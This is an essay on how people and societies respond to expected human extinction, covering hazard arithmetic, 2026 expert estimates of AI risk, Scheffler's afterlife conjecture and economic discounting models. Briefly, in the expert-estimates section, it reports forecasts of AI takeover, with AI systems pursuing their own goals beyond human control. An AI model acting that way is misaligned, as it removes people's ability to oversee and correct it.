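# How people and societies respond to expected human extinction

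## What it means to expect extinction within a century

Human extinction is the death of every human being, leaving no descendants. Some people expect it within a century, and so within the lives of children already born, or think it likely enough to plan for. The causes they have in mind include nuclear war, engineered disease, a ruined climate and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have asked whether people who expect extinction still find their work worth doing, whether they go on saving, having children and cooperating, and whether they try to prevent extinction or to leave something for whoever comes next. Nobody has observed a society that knew it was the last one, so much of the evidence comes from similar cases, such as fear of nuclear war, sects whose predicted doomsday did not happen, and online worlds whose operators had announced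 the day of deletion. These cases differ from extinction, and from one another, in ways that are easy to miss without definitions.

### Extinction, collapse and apocalypse

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI might kill everyone, points out that a catastrophe that kills billions is not extinction if some people survive. Anyone who argues that a disaster would end humanity therefore has to name a further mechanism that would kill the survivors, wherever they are. The collapse of civilization is not such a mechanism, and extinction could happen without a collapse first. Storing food and learning to farm make sense for someone who expects collapse, but not for someone who expects extinction.

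An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a lasting loss of control to AI. Eight billion people could live through a catastrophe of the second kind. People discussing AI often conflate extinction with existential catastrophe, and they usually use two related terms as well: superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

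Religions have foretold the end of the world for millennia, but the intellectual historian Thomas Moynihan, who wrote *X-Risk*, a book on how people came to conceive of extinction, argues that a religious apocalypse is different from extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order. In the Christian version, God sorts the good souls from the bad, and the ultimate good arrives whatever any one person does. After an extinction, the physical world carries on with nobody in it to find it good or bad, and the effort to make it better stops. Moynihan concludes that nothing is at stake in an apocalypse, while potentially everything is at stake in an extinction. A believer might object that her own soul is at stake in an apocalypse, but Moynihan is considering how things turn out for the world as a whole.

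He also thinks the modern idea of extinction is recent. From Aristotle onward, most Western thinkers assumed that whatever can exist either always exists or comes back, so humanity would return if it ever vanished. Lucretius wrote in the first century BC that the world would one day perish, but he still denied that any kind of creature could have a final member. The assumption weakened only in the nineteenth century, as people absorbed the evidence that the Earth had existed long before any minds did. This history matters for interpreting polls in which about a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, because an end that God brings about, with an afterlife to follow, is not extinction.

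### The arithmetic of the hazard

People state their expectations over a decade, a century or no period at all, and the figures mean little side by side until someone converts them. The useful common unit is the extinction hazard: the chance that humanity dies out in a given year, provided it has survived until then. If the hazard $h$ stays the same every year, the chance of surviving $T$ years is $(1-h)^T$. A chance $P$ of extinction within $T$ years therefore corresponds to

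$$h = 1-(1-P)^{1/T}.$$

A 50% chance of extinction over a century is about 0.7% a year. The annual figure is higher than 0.5% because humanity faces the risk in later years only if it survives the earlier ones. A 30% chance over three years is about 11% a year. A 10% chance over ten years is a little over 1% a year, which would add up to a 65% chance of extinction if it persisted for a century.

A 30% chance of extinction over three years works out to about 11% a year. If that yearly risk continued for a century, humanity would have less than one chance in 100,000 of surviving. But someone who gives the 30% estimate need not expect the risk to stay that high. They may think it will be high while people build the first superintelligence and much lower afterwards. If it fell to 0.1% a year after the first three years, humanity would have about a 64% chance of surviving the century. Two people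 could therefore give a pollster the same three-year estimate, though only the one who expects the risk to fall would have much reason to plan for old age.

Economists use a related quantity, the discount rate, which is how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, $100 due next year counts as about $97 today. The risk of extinction is one reason to discount future benefits, since there may be nobody left to enjoy them.

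### Four features of the belief

How people respond to expected extinction depends on whether they think it is certain or only probable, whether they expect it at a particular date, whether they think anyone can prevent it, and whether they expect it to come suddenly or slowly.

Someone who is certain that extinction is coming can abandon any project that would only bring benefits afterwards. But a person who puts the chance at 10% over the next decade needs plans that work whether or not it happens, because by their own estimate there is a 90% chance that ordinary life and its obligations will continue through the decade. Most people who worry about extinction today are in this second position, though the word "expect" tends to make them sound certain.

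People who expect extinction on a known day can reason backward from it. There will be a last harvest, and before it a last loan that anyone could repay, and lenders who can see that last loan coming may refuse the one before. If extinction may come at any time, there is no final day to reason back from. Under a constant hazard of 0.7% a year, humanity has an even chance of surviving another hundred years, and if it is still here in fifty years, it will again have an even chance of another hundred. A dated prophecy also fails publicly when the day passes, whereas a very long period of survival is compatible with an undated risk of 1% a year.

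An estimate of the chance of extinction means something different when people can change that chance. The chance that an unstoppable asteroid will hit Earth is the same whatever people think about it. But the danger from an invention depends on what companies and governments decide, and those decisions may depend on how dangerous they believe the invention is, so a forecast of extinction can help prevent what it predicts. People can also blame someone for this kind of danger, unlike an asteroid impact.

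Extinction could happen slowly, without anyone dying early. If births stopped, the youngest generation would grow old with no one after it, and the last people would die roughly a century after the last birth. (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that losing the ability to reproduce is not yet extinction, because some surviving technology might reverse the loss.) Sudden extinction combines one's own early death with the end of everyone else, so a person who dreads nuclear war may mostly dread dying early. Philosophers have often used the slow case because it separates these two losses.

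The combinations matter when one case is used as evidence for another. A sect that awaits a flood on a named night believes the disaster is certain, dated, sudden and beyond human prevention. AI researchers who fear extinction typically also expect it to be sudden, but they consider it probable rather than certain, undated and preventable. The sect's behavior on the morning after the named night is therefore only weak evidence of what the researchers will do.

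### What experts and AI insiders said by late 2026

In September 2026, estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which AI researchers had shared among themselves for years, reached the general public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the two best-known American AI developers, resigned from Anthropic and accused such companies of gambling with people's lives in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, a line also quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Spread evenly over a decade, a 10%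 chance is a risk of just over 1% a year.

Axios has reported several well-known estimates of the risk from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk put the risk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. The common shorthand for such estimates, p(doom), is also ambiguous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. At the extremes, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

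More insiders gave video interviews that autumn to Palisade Research, a non-profit. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, a figure he found absurdly high. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade recruited the interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they do not represent their profession.

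On 9 November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano warned of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano co-invented the method that trains chatbots on human feedback, and by then he was a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In the transcript, which Wiblin (2026) introduces in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and no person could stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he also thinks people could survive one. His forecast is therefore of existential catastrophe, and extinction is one form it could take.

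In Toronto, Christiano said that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make takeover "something like a coin flip", but he hoped the real figure was much lower because nobody would go quite that fast. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports the more specific estimates he gave two months earlier, in September, when he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These estimates imply that the risk rises from 4% in the first year to an average of nearly 6% a year over the next two. His shortest timelines are unusual even among people who work on these dangers. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most of that community expected the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, and considered none of them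 inevitable.

Famous insiders are a selected group, but the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers more widely since 2016. For its latest survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, it e-mailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. For the general question on the worst outcomes, respondents estimated the chance that AI would either wipe out humanity or leave it severely disempowered for good. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%.

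Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a median of 5% for the previous wave in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Respondents seem to favour round numbers, so a fairly small group moving from 5% to 10% could have shifted the median by itself. The disagreement among respondents is more striking than the trend. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of the 2024 respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

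The general question also sets no time limit, so nobody can turn its 10% into a yearly hazard. AI Impacts has asked other versions, including one limited to the next 100 years. Its methods *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for most of these versions in 2023. Five per cent over a century is about 0.05% a year, roughly a twentieth of the hazard in Hubinger's estimate.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a narrower event: AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10% if, by 2030, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Sudden extinction would kill far more than 10% of people, so the same experts must think it less likely still. Part of the gap between their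 estimates and those of the AI Impacts respondents presumably comes from the wording, since humanity could be disempowered without losing a tenth of its members.

### Why the numbers are judgements

Insurers can estimate how likely a house is to burn down because many houses have burned. Estimates of human extinction have no such record to draw on, because it has never happened and no one would be left to record it if it had. Christiano told his audience that he had no quantitative model and no reference class, meaning no set of comparable past events, and that any number expresses "someone's subjective opinion". Hinton has described such estimates, presumably including his own, as gut feeling.

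Judgements can still be good or bad, but forecasters usually assess them by checking many against events, which works poorly for extinction. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute a 10% estimate, and if humanity died out, nobody would be left to check it. The answers also seem to depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines were as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked the similar question of when every occupation would be automated, they gave 2098.

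Survey results also depend on who answers. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and staff of the leading companies, who now publish less, are probably underrepresented among them. Those insiders know more about the newest systems, but they also have interests of their own. Many people read Hubinger's post as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a planned public share sale, though others thought the post was a blunder. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it seems. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got a median answer of exactly 10%. He thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls.

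A low estimate of extinction risk is also hard to interpret, because it may come from someone who thinks the technology is harmless or from someone who thinks it is deadly but expects governments to stop it in time. As a commenter on Hanania's article observes, it makes no sense to cite the second person's low estimate as a reason for governments to do nothing.

People who give a high probability of extinction do not necessarily live by it. Portfolio mentions another study, in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Axios suggests that people inside an AI company can say 10% to mean that they are very uncertain about something without precedent, but passengers would want to get off a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety gave them that figure before take-off.

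## Whether projects keep their value if humanity ends soon

A cancer researcher may still find her work worth doing if she believes a cure is sixty years off and expects to die before then. It is less clear that she would continue if she expected everyone else to be dead too. In *The Afterlife*, lectures given at Berkeley, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses this contrast to argue that people rely on others living on after them far more than they realize. He calls this survival of other people the collective afterlife, without meaning anything supernatural. The book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) contains the lectures and replies by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt and two other philosophers.

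### From the asteroid to the infertile world

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, a woman learns that she will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. He thinks few people in her position would be indifferent just because they would not be there to see it, so people must care about more than their own experiences. He also doubts that she would weigh the end of love and art against the end of torture before deciding whether to be upset. He is most interested in her plans, and predicts that many of them would come to matter less, meaning that she would see weaker reasons to pursue them, care less how they went, and doubt that they were worthwhile at all.

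The asteroid is a flawed test, though, because it will kill everyone she loves who outlives her by a month, and horror at that might explain her whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to the infertility scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years and humanity is dying out without anyone having to die early. James imagines people losing interest in nearly everything, including sex, which the government tries to revive by opening pornography shops. Scheffler concedes that neither a novelist's guesses nor his own have special authority. He needs only a modest version of them, the afterlife conjecture, which holds that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them.

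Scheffler bases his conclusion on a comparison with ordinary life. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, yet world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, and most people go on with their work. For people already living, the infertile world differs only in that no new people will arrive. If that difference would make their activities seem pointless, while the certainty of their own deaths does not, then in one respect the arrival of strangers matters more to them than their own survival. Scheffler means that people depend on future generations for confidence in their own projects, not that they would generally sacrifice themselves for those generations. He also draws a comparison with the loss of faith in heaven, since many people who expect no life after death still lead full and busy lives.

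One objection is that the people in the novel are merely in shock because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler replies that a generation raised to know it was the last would lack confidence from the start. Another is that they fear growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler grants that this would be a real worry, but finds it incredible that robot carers would let people face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. Both replies rest on his sense of what is plausible, so a reader with different intuitions has little reason to accept them.

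Scheffler also asks whether believing in a future would be enough. Suppose a drug could make people in the infertile world falsely believe that humanity would continue. He expects that they would not think the drug as good as a real future, which suggests that people take the value of their activities to depend on what actually happens to humanity. They might be wrong, and he acknowledges that the conjecture directly supports only a claim about attitudes. It leaves open whether a person who lost heart would be justified, and much of the criticism concerns this gap between attitudes and justification.

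### Which projects depend on the future

Cancer researchers might run out of time before they found a cure, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only until the asteroid arrived. Much other science has at least one of these problems, and so do many political reforms and efforts to protect the environment. The conjecture is strongest for projects like these, because most of the people they are meant to help would never exist.

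Even here, the kind of extinction matters. In the infertile world, the youngest people would have most of their lives ahead of them, and more of them would get cancer as they aged. A cure found within twenty years could help many of them, so oncologists might have more reason to hurry than to quit. Altshuler makes a similar point about wildlife in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*. Protecting the African rhino from people is futile if an asteroid is about to destroy the planet, but it may become more urgent if humans are dying out and the rhino only has to outlast them.

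A building's value depends on how long people expect to use it. If people could no longer have children, a house that will shelter a family for forty years would lose little value, but a sea wall built to last two centuries would lose a lot. Efforts to carry on a tradition or help a nation flourish would also lose a lot, because they aim to sustain something that would be certain to end.

Scheffler is less sure about scholarship and music. A string quartet has no practical aim that extinction would defeat, but composers and scholars usually have an audience in mind, and soon there would be no audience. He imagines a historian who loses faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history. The historian may be making a mistake, or he may be discovering that the research was valuable partly because of its place in a continuing human history. Scheffler sees some appeal in both views.

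The conjecture is weakest for pleasures such as a good meal. Scheffler suggests that people enjoy these as part of a good human life, and that their idea of a good life may depend on having a place in a chain of generations. This is an elaborate explanation for why a hungry person would enjoy dinner less. He thinks that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would keep much of its importance. A hotel in Monopoly never mattered outside the game, so extinction cannot make it pointless. But people may play board games partly to rest from things that matter, and if few things still mattered, they might no longer want that rest.

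Extinction is certain in all of these scenarios, so they give someone who puts the chance at 10% over the next decade little reason to feel discouraged.

### Whether people would recover, and whether they should

Susan Wolf thinks Scheffler is too gloomy. She accepts that the news would unsettle people at first, but according to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she sees no good reason why they shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time to make beautiful things, learn and help one another. In a footnote, Scheffler discusses Dan Moller's argument that people prove surprisingly resilient after losing a husband or wife. He sets it aside because it concerns losses that have already happened, while he is writing about losses that people foresee. Still, if people tend to recover from the death of a spouse, the decades of universal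 listlessness that James describes seem a less safe prediction. But bereaved people recover in a society that is carrying on, which people in the infertile world would not have.

Harry Frankfurt objects that extinction need not affect anything people value for its own sake. An artist may find it enormously satisfying to paint a marvelous picture even if nobody will be there to admire it after doomsday. Altshuler replies that thinking an activity valuable is different from being moved to do it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will swallow the island shortly after his death, and asks whether Frankfurt would still write his reply to Scheffler. Altshuler suspects that most people would not, since they want their work to reach competent judges. But the example also removes the living audience, which a painter in the infertile world would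 have for decades. Altshuler acknowledges this and suggests that artists need continuing approval to be sure that their work is more than a fad, which may be true of some artists but hardly seems true of a wedding band.

The infertile world could even serve as evidence against Scheffler. People there might come to value different things, as people do when they retire or fall ill, without ceasing to value things altogether. Some of what makes the scenario so bleak is also unrelated to posterity, such as the very last survivors' lack of company.

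In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman asks how people ought to react rather than how they would. He imagines a sculptor, Alice, hired to carve an ice sculpture for a single evening. It will melt by dawn, and no one may photograph it. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to conclude that the sculpture is now worth less, because the guests will enjoy it just as much. He adds that most jobs are more like Alice's than like cancer research, because they mainly serve people who are already alive.

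People whose projects lose value could take up others. Timmerman thinks most people could be compensated, meaning they could still make their lives at least as valuable as they reasonably expected before the news. They could fight global poverty, where one person's money and effort can save hundreds of lives, whereas someone equally good would probably replace a cancer researcher who resigned. A doomed society would also need more therapists, and it could stop saving resources for later generations. However, he assumes that society stays orderly, that its population is as large as today's and that most people have many years left. Even a researcher whose life turned out as valuable as she expected would lose something, because she could already have fought poverty and now has fewer good options. If Scheffler is right about motivation, the people who ought to switch projects might also be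 too dispirited to do so, a possibility Timmerman leaves open.

Timmerman thinks people can reasonably regret the end of humanity even if their own lives go as well as they had hoped. He compares it to a case in which astronomers have good evidence that intelligent beings will soon flourish on another planet for hundreds of millions of years, then find that a black hole will destroy the planet first. He thinks people should be sorry about this, although nobody alive is worse off.

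### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

Some of Scheffler's statements go well beyond the afterlife conjecture. He writes that humanity must have a future if "the very idea that things matter" is to remain secure. Mark Johnston, who reviewed the book in Boston Review, argues that anyone who accepts this will find it hard not to require more than humanity's survival. A future in which humans were docile food for aliens would demoralize Johnston as much as no future at all. On this view, people need a future that contains worthwhile lives.

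If a generation's lives can be worthwhile only when a later generation's are too, then no generation has ever lived worthwhile lives. Humanity will end eventually, so if any generations lived worthwhile lives, one of them would be the last to do so. No worthwhile lives would follow that generation's, so by the rule its own would not be worthwhile. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's return comes from later investors, so the scheme is worthless unless new investors keep arriving forever. He concludes that there must be some value that doesn't depend on later generations, and he finds it in the pleasure people take in food, music, conversation, love and raising children.

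The best reply for Scheffler is that dependence on the future comes in degrees. He says that many things would matter less, not that everything would become worthless, and he allows for exceptions. Neither philosopher puts it this way, but a simple model makes the point. Let each generation's life have some value of its own, $a$, and gain a fraction $b$ of the value of the next generation's life:

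$$v_n = a + b\,v_{n+1}, \qquad 0 < b < 1.$$

The last generation gets only $a$. If $b$ is one half, its parents' generation gets $1.5a$ and its grandparents' gets $1.75a$. Any generation ten or more before the last gets $2a$, to within 0.1%. If $a$ were zero, every generation would get nothing, as in Johnston's Ponzi scheme. So Johnston is right that some value has to be independent of later generations, and Scheffler can still be right that the last people would lose a great deal.

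### Why distant extinction troubles people less

In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. If it were due shortly after Alvy's death, Scheffler thinks, the boy might have a point. Scheffler is not sure people have a reason to treat the two cases so differently. He guesses that they cannot fit billions of years into the scale on which they judge what matters, so they do not know how to think about such a long time.

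That would make calm about the distant future a failure of imagination, but the model above suggests that the calm may be reasonable, because an end ten generations away takes almost nothing from the people alive now. Timmerman's view also supports this. He holds that regret should partly reflect how far the world falls short of what a person had good reason to expect, and nobody who has heard that the Sun will die has good reason to expect humanity to live on Earth forever.

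Scheffler hopes that people who recognize their dependence on posterity will do more to protect it. But Johnston points out in a review that someone who needs humanity to continue only so that her own life keeps its point may need just a few more generations. That need would give her no reason to worry about a disaster five hundred years from now. Wolf and Frankfurt raise a similar objection to Scheffler's claim that his scenarios reveal the limits of egoism, since a person who fears losing the point of her own life is thinking at least partly of herself. Scheffler answered that it matters little whether this is called egoism.

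### Whether strangers matter more than oneself

The comparison between strangers' survival and one's own is the weakest part of the argument. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, shows the problem with the example of a traveler who sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. The trip is worth 110 to her with all the fruit, 100 with only the oranges, and nothing without fruit, because she will die. If she loses the apples and then the oranges, the apples seem to be worth 10 and the oranges 100. If she loses the oranges first, these values seem to be reversed.

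People already know that they will die. If everyone became infertile, they would lose future generations too, and what horrifies them may be the loss of both. A fair comparison of the two losses also needs a case in which everyone now alive lives on indefinitely and nobody else is ever born. Hiller suspects that many people, perhaps most, would prefer that case to the world as it is, though he calls this an armchair conjecture and notes that some philosophers think an endless life would be tedious.

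In Scheffler's own test, he would rather die early and have humanity survive than live longer as the only person on Earth, but that choice may mostly reveal a dread of solitude. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a better version to him, in which you either die early and humanity survives, or live a long life and humanity ends when you die. In Johnston's harsher test, everyone you love is in a prison that bombs will destroy in an hour. You can save them, but then a device will wipe out humanity after they have all died naturally. Even mild goodwill toward strangers might decide the choice, because they far outnumber anyone's friends, so Johnston also tries a version in which your own people are half of humanity. He admits that he does not know what he would choose.

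Johnston also objects that something can be necessary for everything people value without being what they value most. For example, nobody could value anything without the Big Bang, but people don't care about it more than about their children. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection, using oxygen as the example. He replied that people also care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and that they would see humanity's end as a reason for other things to matter less, whereas a lack of oxygen would just stop them caring. His reply distinguishes humanity from oxygen, but it does not show that strangers matter more than one's own family.

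These objections weaken the comparison but not the afterlife conjecture. The cancer researcher might care less about future patients if she could live forever, but she is mortal, and her work would still lose its point if there were going to be no patients.

Altshuler thinks that concern for posterity is itself a concern for personal survival. He argues that human projects are adaptations to mortality. Because one lifetime is too short to finish much, people join undertakings that others will continue. They also want to leave traces that express who they were. He draws on Derek Parfit, who held that survival is a matter of degree and took some comfort in thinking that other people would remember him and act on his advice after his death. If such connections amount to a modest kind of survival, people need posterity because it lets something of them survive. This account fits the novelist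 who hopes for readers in 2200 better than the cancer researcher, who presumably wants strangers to get well whether or not they have heard of her. Altshuler allows that people may have other reasons to care about posterity.

It seems to follow that people who have just thought about their own deaths should cling harder to whatever will outlast them. Psychologists had some Canadians write about their own deaths and others write about dental pain, then asked how long Canada would exist, on a scale from 0 to 10,000 or more years. According to PsyPost's *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife* (2021), the reminder of death added an average of 2,382 years to the estimates of those who identified strongly with their country. The researchers did not find the effect when they repeated the study with another 116 students. Even a reliable effect would have been only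 indirect support, because people can believe that Canada will last without needing it to.

### Tests on ordinary people

How people would react to the infertile world is an empirical question, but philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions to answer it. Scheffler also excludes people who believe in a personal afterlife from his "we", so he makes no firm prediction about a large share of the people an ordinary survey would reach. The public radio program To The Best Of Our Knowledge invited its listeners to take a survey about the doomsday scenario in *If the Earth Was Destined to Die ... A Thought Experiment*, but people who choose to answer such a survey don't represent the wider population well.

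Coleman, Caviola and colleagues came closer in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*. They asked people to compare a humanity of one million people at a time lasting 300,000 years with a humanity of one billion at a time lasting 300 years. Both scenarios had 300 billion years of human life and equal happiness. People preferred the smaller, longer-lasting humanity, so they seem to want humanity to continue for some reason beyond the amount of happy life. The researchers' summary doesn't give the number of participants or the strength of the preference.

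The result fits Scheffler's view that the continuation of humanity matters to people in its own right. It does not show that their own work would seem pointless without it, since someone can want a tradition to last for centuries and still enjoy taking part in its final year. Coleman and colleagues planned a follow-up on whether the preference comes from a greater sense of personal meaning, which would bear on the conjecture more directly. Surveys of how bad people think extinction would be, such as Schubert, Caviola and Faber's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), do not bear on it directly.

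A better experiment might ask some people already working on long projects to imagine the infertile world and others to imagine only their own deaths, then compare how much of the work they would drop. Participants would still be predicting their own feelings, which people may do badly. People's behavior when something familiar is really ending is probably better evidence, although these endings are always smaller than human extinction. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* describes a study of Hong Kong residents of various ages shortly before the territory's handover to China, who turned toward familiar relationships and away from new ones, much as people do in old age. This agrees with Scheffler's expectation that friendship would keep its value. In an online game whose operator was about to delete it, players stopped advancing their characters, as he would expect of a project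 whose rewards lie in the future.

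## How a risk of extinction changes the weight given to the future

Someone can think a project is worthwhile and still not start it, because its benefits are thirty years away and there may be no one left to enjoy them. How much that person should discount the benefits depends a good deal on who has to be alive to receive them.

### Death and extinction in the discount rate

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) separate two reasons a person might not see a future benefit. In their model, people of every age have the same chance $m$ of dying in a given year, and humanity faces an extinction hazard $M$. They leave out every other source of impatience.

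A selfish person enjoys a benefit in year $t$ only if she escapes both dangers in every year until then, so she gives it the weight

$$(1-m)^t(1-M)^t.$$

For small risks, she therefore discounts the future at about $m+M$ a year. The two risks count the same to her because she would die either way.

Now suppose she cares about her descendants as much as about herself. Her death no longer cancels the benefit if a child has taken her place. When births add a fraction $b$ to the family each year, the weight on year $t$ becomes

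$$\left[(1-M)(1-m)(1+b)\right]^t.$$

In a family of constant size, births exactly offset deaths, so $(1-m)(1+b)=1$. Births cannot offset extinction, so only the factor $(1-M)^t$ remains. A society of constant size that cares equally about all its generations also discounts at $M$ in the long run.

With $m$ at 1%, a rise in $M$ from 0.1% to 1% takes the selfish person's rate from 1.1% to 2% and the family's from 0.1% to 1%. Both rates rise by 0.9 points, so both parties give a benefit thirty years away about 24% less weight than before. The selfish person's weight falls from 72% to 55%, and the family's from 97% to 74%. The tenfold rise in the family's rate therefore doesn't mean that extinction matters far more to people who care about their descendants.

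After a terminal diagnosis, a selfish patient has little reason to plan ahead, but one who cares about her children can plan much as before, because they will receive what she leaves. An equal rise in the risk of human extinction would not leave her that reason to plan, because extinction would kill her children too. Growiec and Prettner conclude that news of likely extinction should make people at least as impatient as news of their own likely death, and more impatient if they care about their descendants.

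If a society of constant size faces a 50% chance of extinction over a century, or about 0.7% a year, a benefit thirty years away keeps 81% of its weight. If the risk stays at 11% a year, which is equivalent to a 30% chance over three years, the benefit keeps only 3%. If the risk instead falls from 11% to 0.1% a year after the first three years, the benefit keeps 68%.

A family that grows by 1% a year and counts each descendant in full would hardly discount at all under a 1% hazard, because the growing number of beneficiaries makes up for the chance that there will be none. People who care only about the average welfare of their descendants would still discount at $M$. Growiec and Prettner also consider preferences that evolved to spread a person's genes. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so one birth does not fully make up for one death, and part of $m$ returns to the discount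 rate. If the date of extinction is known, extinction removes all weight from benefits due after that date but does not reduce the weight of earlier ones.

Some governments allow for catastrophe when they appraise public projects. Britain discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year, according to the UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*. This is made up of 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people will probably be richer later, and 1% for catastrophic risk. Under the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, the 1% covers events such as natural disasters and includes a small premium for risks that strike the whole economy at once. If it covered extinction alone, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving another century.

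Ordinary people might not respond noticeably to a change of this size. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted at an average of 33% a year, although economists usually assume about 5% in models of whole economies. The effect of a rise in the hazard from 0.1% to 1% would be hard to detect in someone who discounts at 33%. There is some evidence, however, that people saved less when they feared nuclear war. The formula also uses the hazard people believe they face, which for many is zero.

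### Whether fear of extinction discourages prevention

Growiec and Prettner conclude from their model that people who take extinction seriously should, paradoxically, be less willing to pay to prevent it. Prevention costs money now, but its benefits come later, and these people give less weight to the future. If they spend less, extinction becomes more likely, which makes them even more impatient. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why governments spend so little on preventing pandemics or dangerous AI, although they also say that governments mostly behave as if the hazard were close to zero.

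The reasoning is sound for a sea wall, which is useful only if humanity survives to benefit from it. But the benefit of prevention is a lower risk of extinction, which gives the whole future more weight. Growiec and Prettner allow for this as the only exception, saying that people might approve an intervention if they were convinced it would lower the risk. The exception is very large, since lowering the risk is the purpose of preventive spending.

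The model itself shows how large. Suppose every year of life is equally good, and a society of constant size can permanently halve its hazard by giving up a fixed share of its welfare each year. At a hazard of $M$, humanity can expect about $1/M$ more years. Halving the hazard doubles that number, so the society gains by giving up any share below one half, whether the hazard is 0.1% or 10%. A selfish person can expect about $1/(m+M)$ more years, and the largest share she would give up is

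$$\frac{M/2}{m+M}.$$

With $m$ at 1%, she would give up about 5% of her welfare for prevention when the hazard is 0.1% and 25% when it is 1%. The higher hazard also makes her more impatient.

The paradox does hold for some kinds of prevention. A measure that removes half a percentage point of risk doubles a society's expected future when the hazard is 1% a year, but lengthens it by only about 5% when the hazard is 10%. A high hazard also makes slow measures less valuable. If a research institute's work would take thirty years to begin reducing a constant hazard of 11% a year, there is only a 3% chance that anyone would be left to protect by then. The paradox also applies fully to spending that people think is futile. Someone who fears a high hazard therefore has good reason to be impatient with slow or minor measures, but not to give up on prevention.

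Economists who study personal safety have described an effect that runs against the paradox. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, illustrate it with Russian roulette, using a six-chamber gun. People tend to value removing the only bullet more than removing one of four. A rational player should pay more to remove one of four, because he still has an even chance of dying with three bullets left, and money is worth less to him if he dies. If it is worth nothing to him then, he should be willing to give up a third of the value he gets from his wealth while alive to go from four bullets to three, but only a sixth to go from one to none.

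The roulette player can spend the money he keeps only if he survives, so when his risk of death is high, he expects to lose little by giving it up. The citizen in Growiec and Prettner's model can spend her money today and be sure of enjoying it. A high risk of extinction should therefore make people more willing to pay for prevention out of their pensions than out of this year's holiday money.

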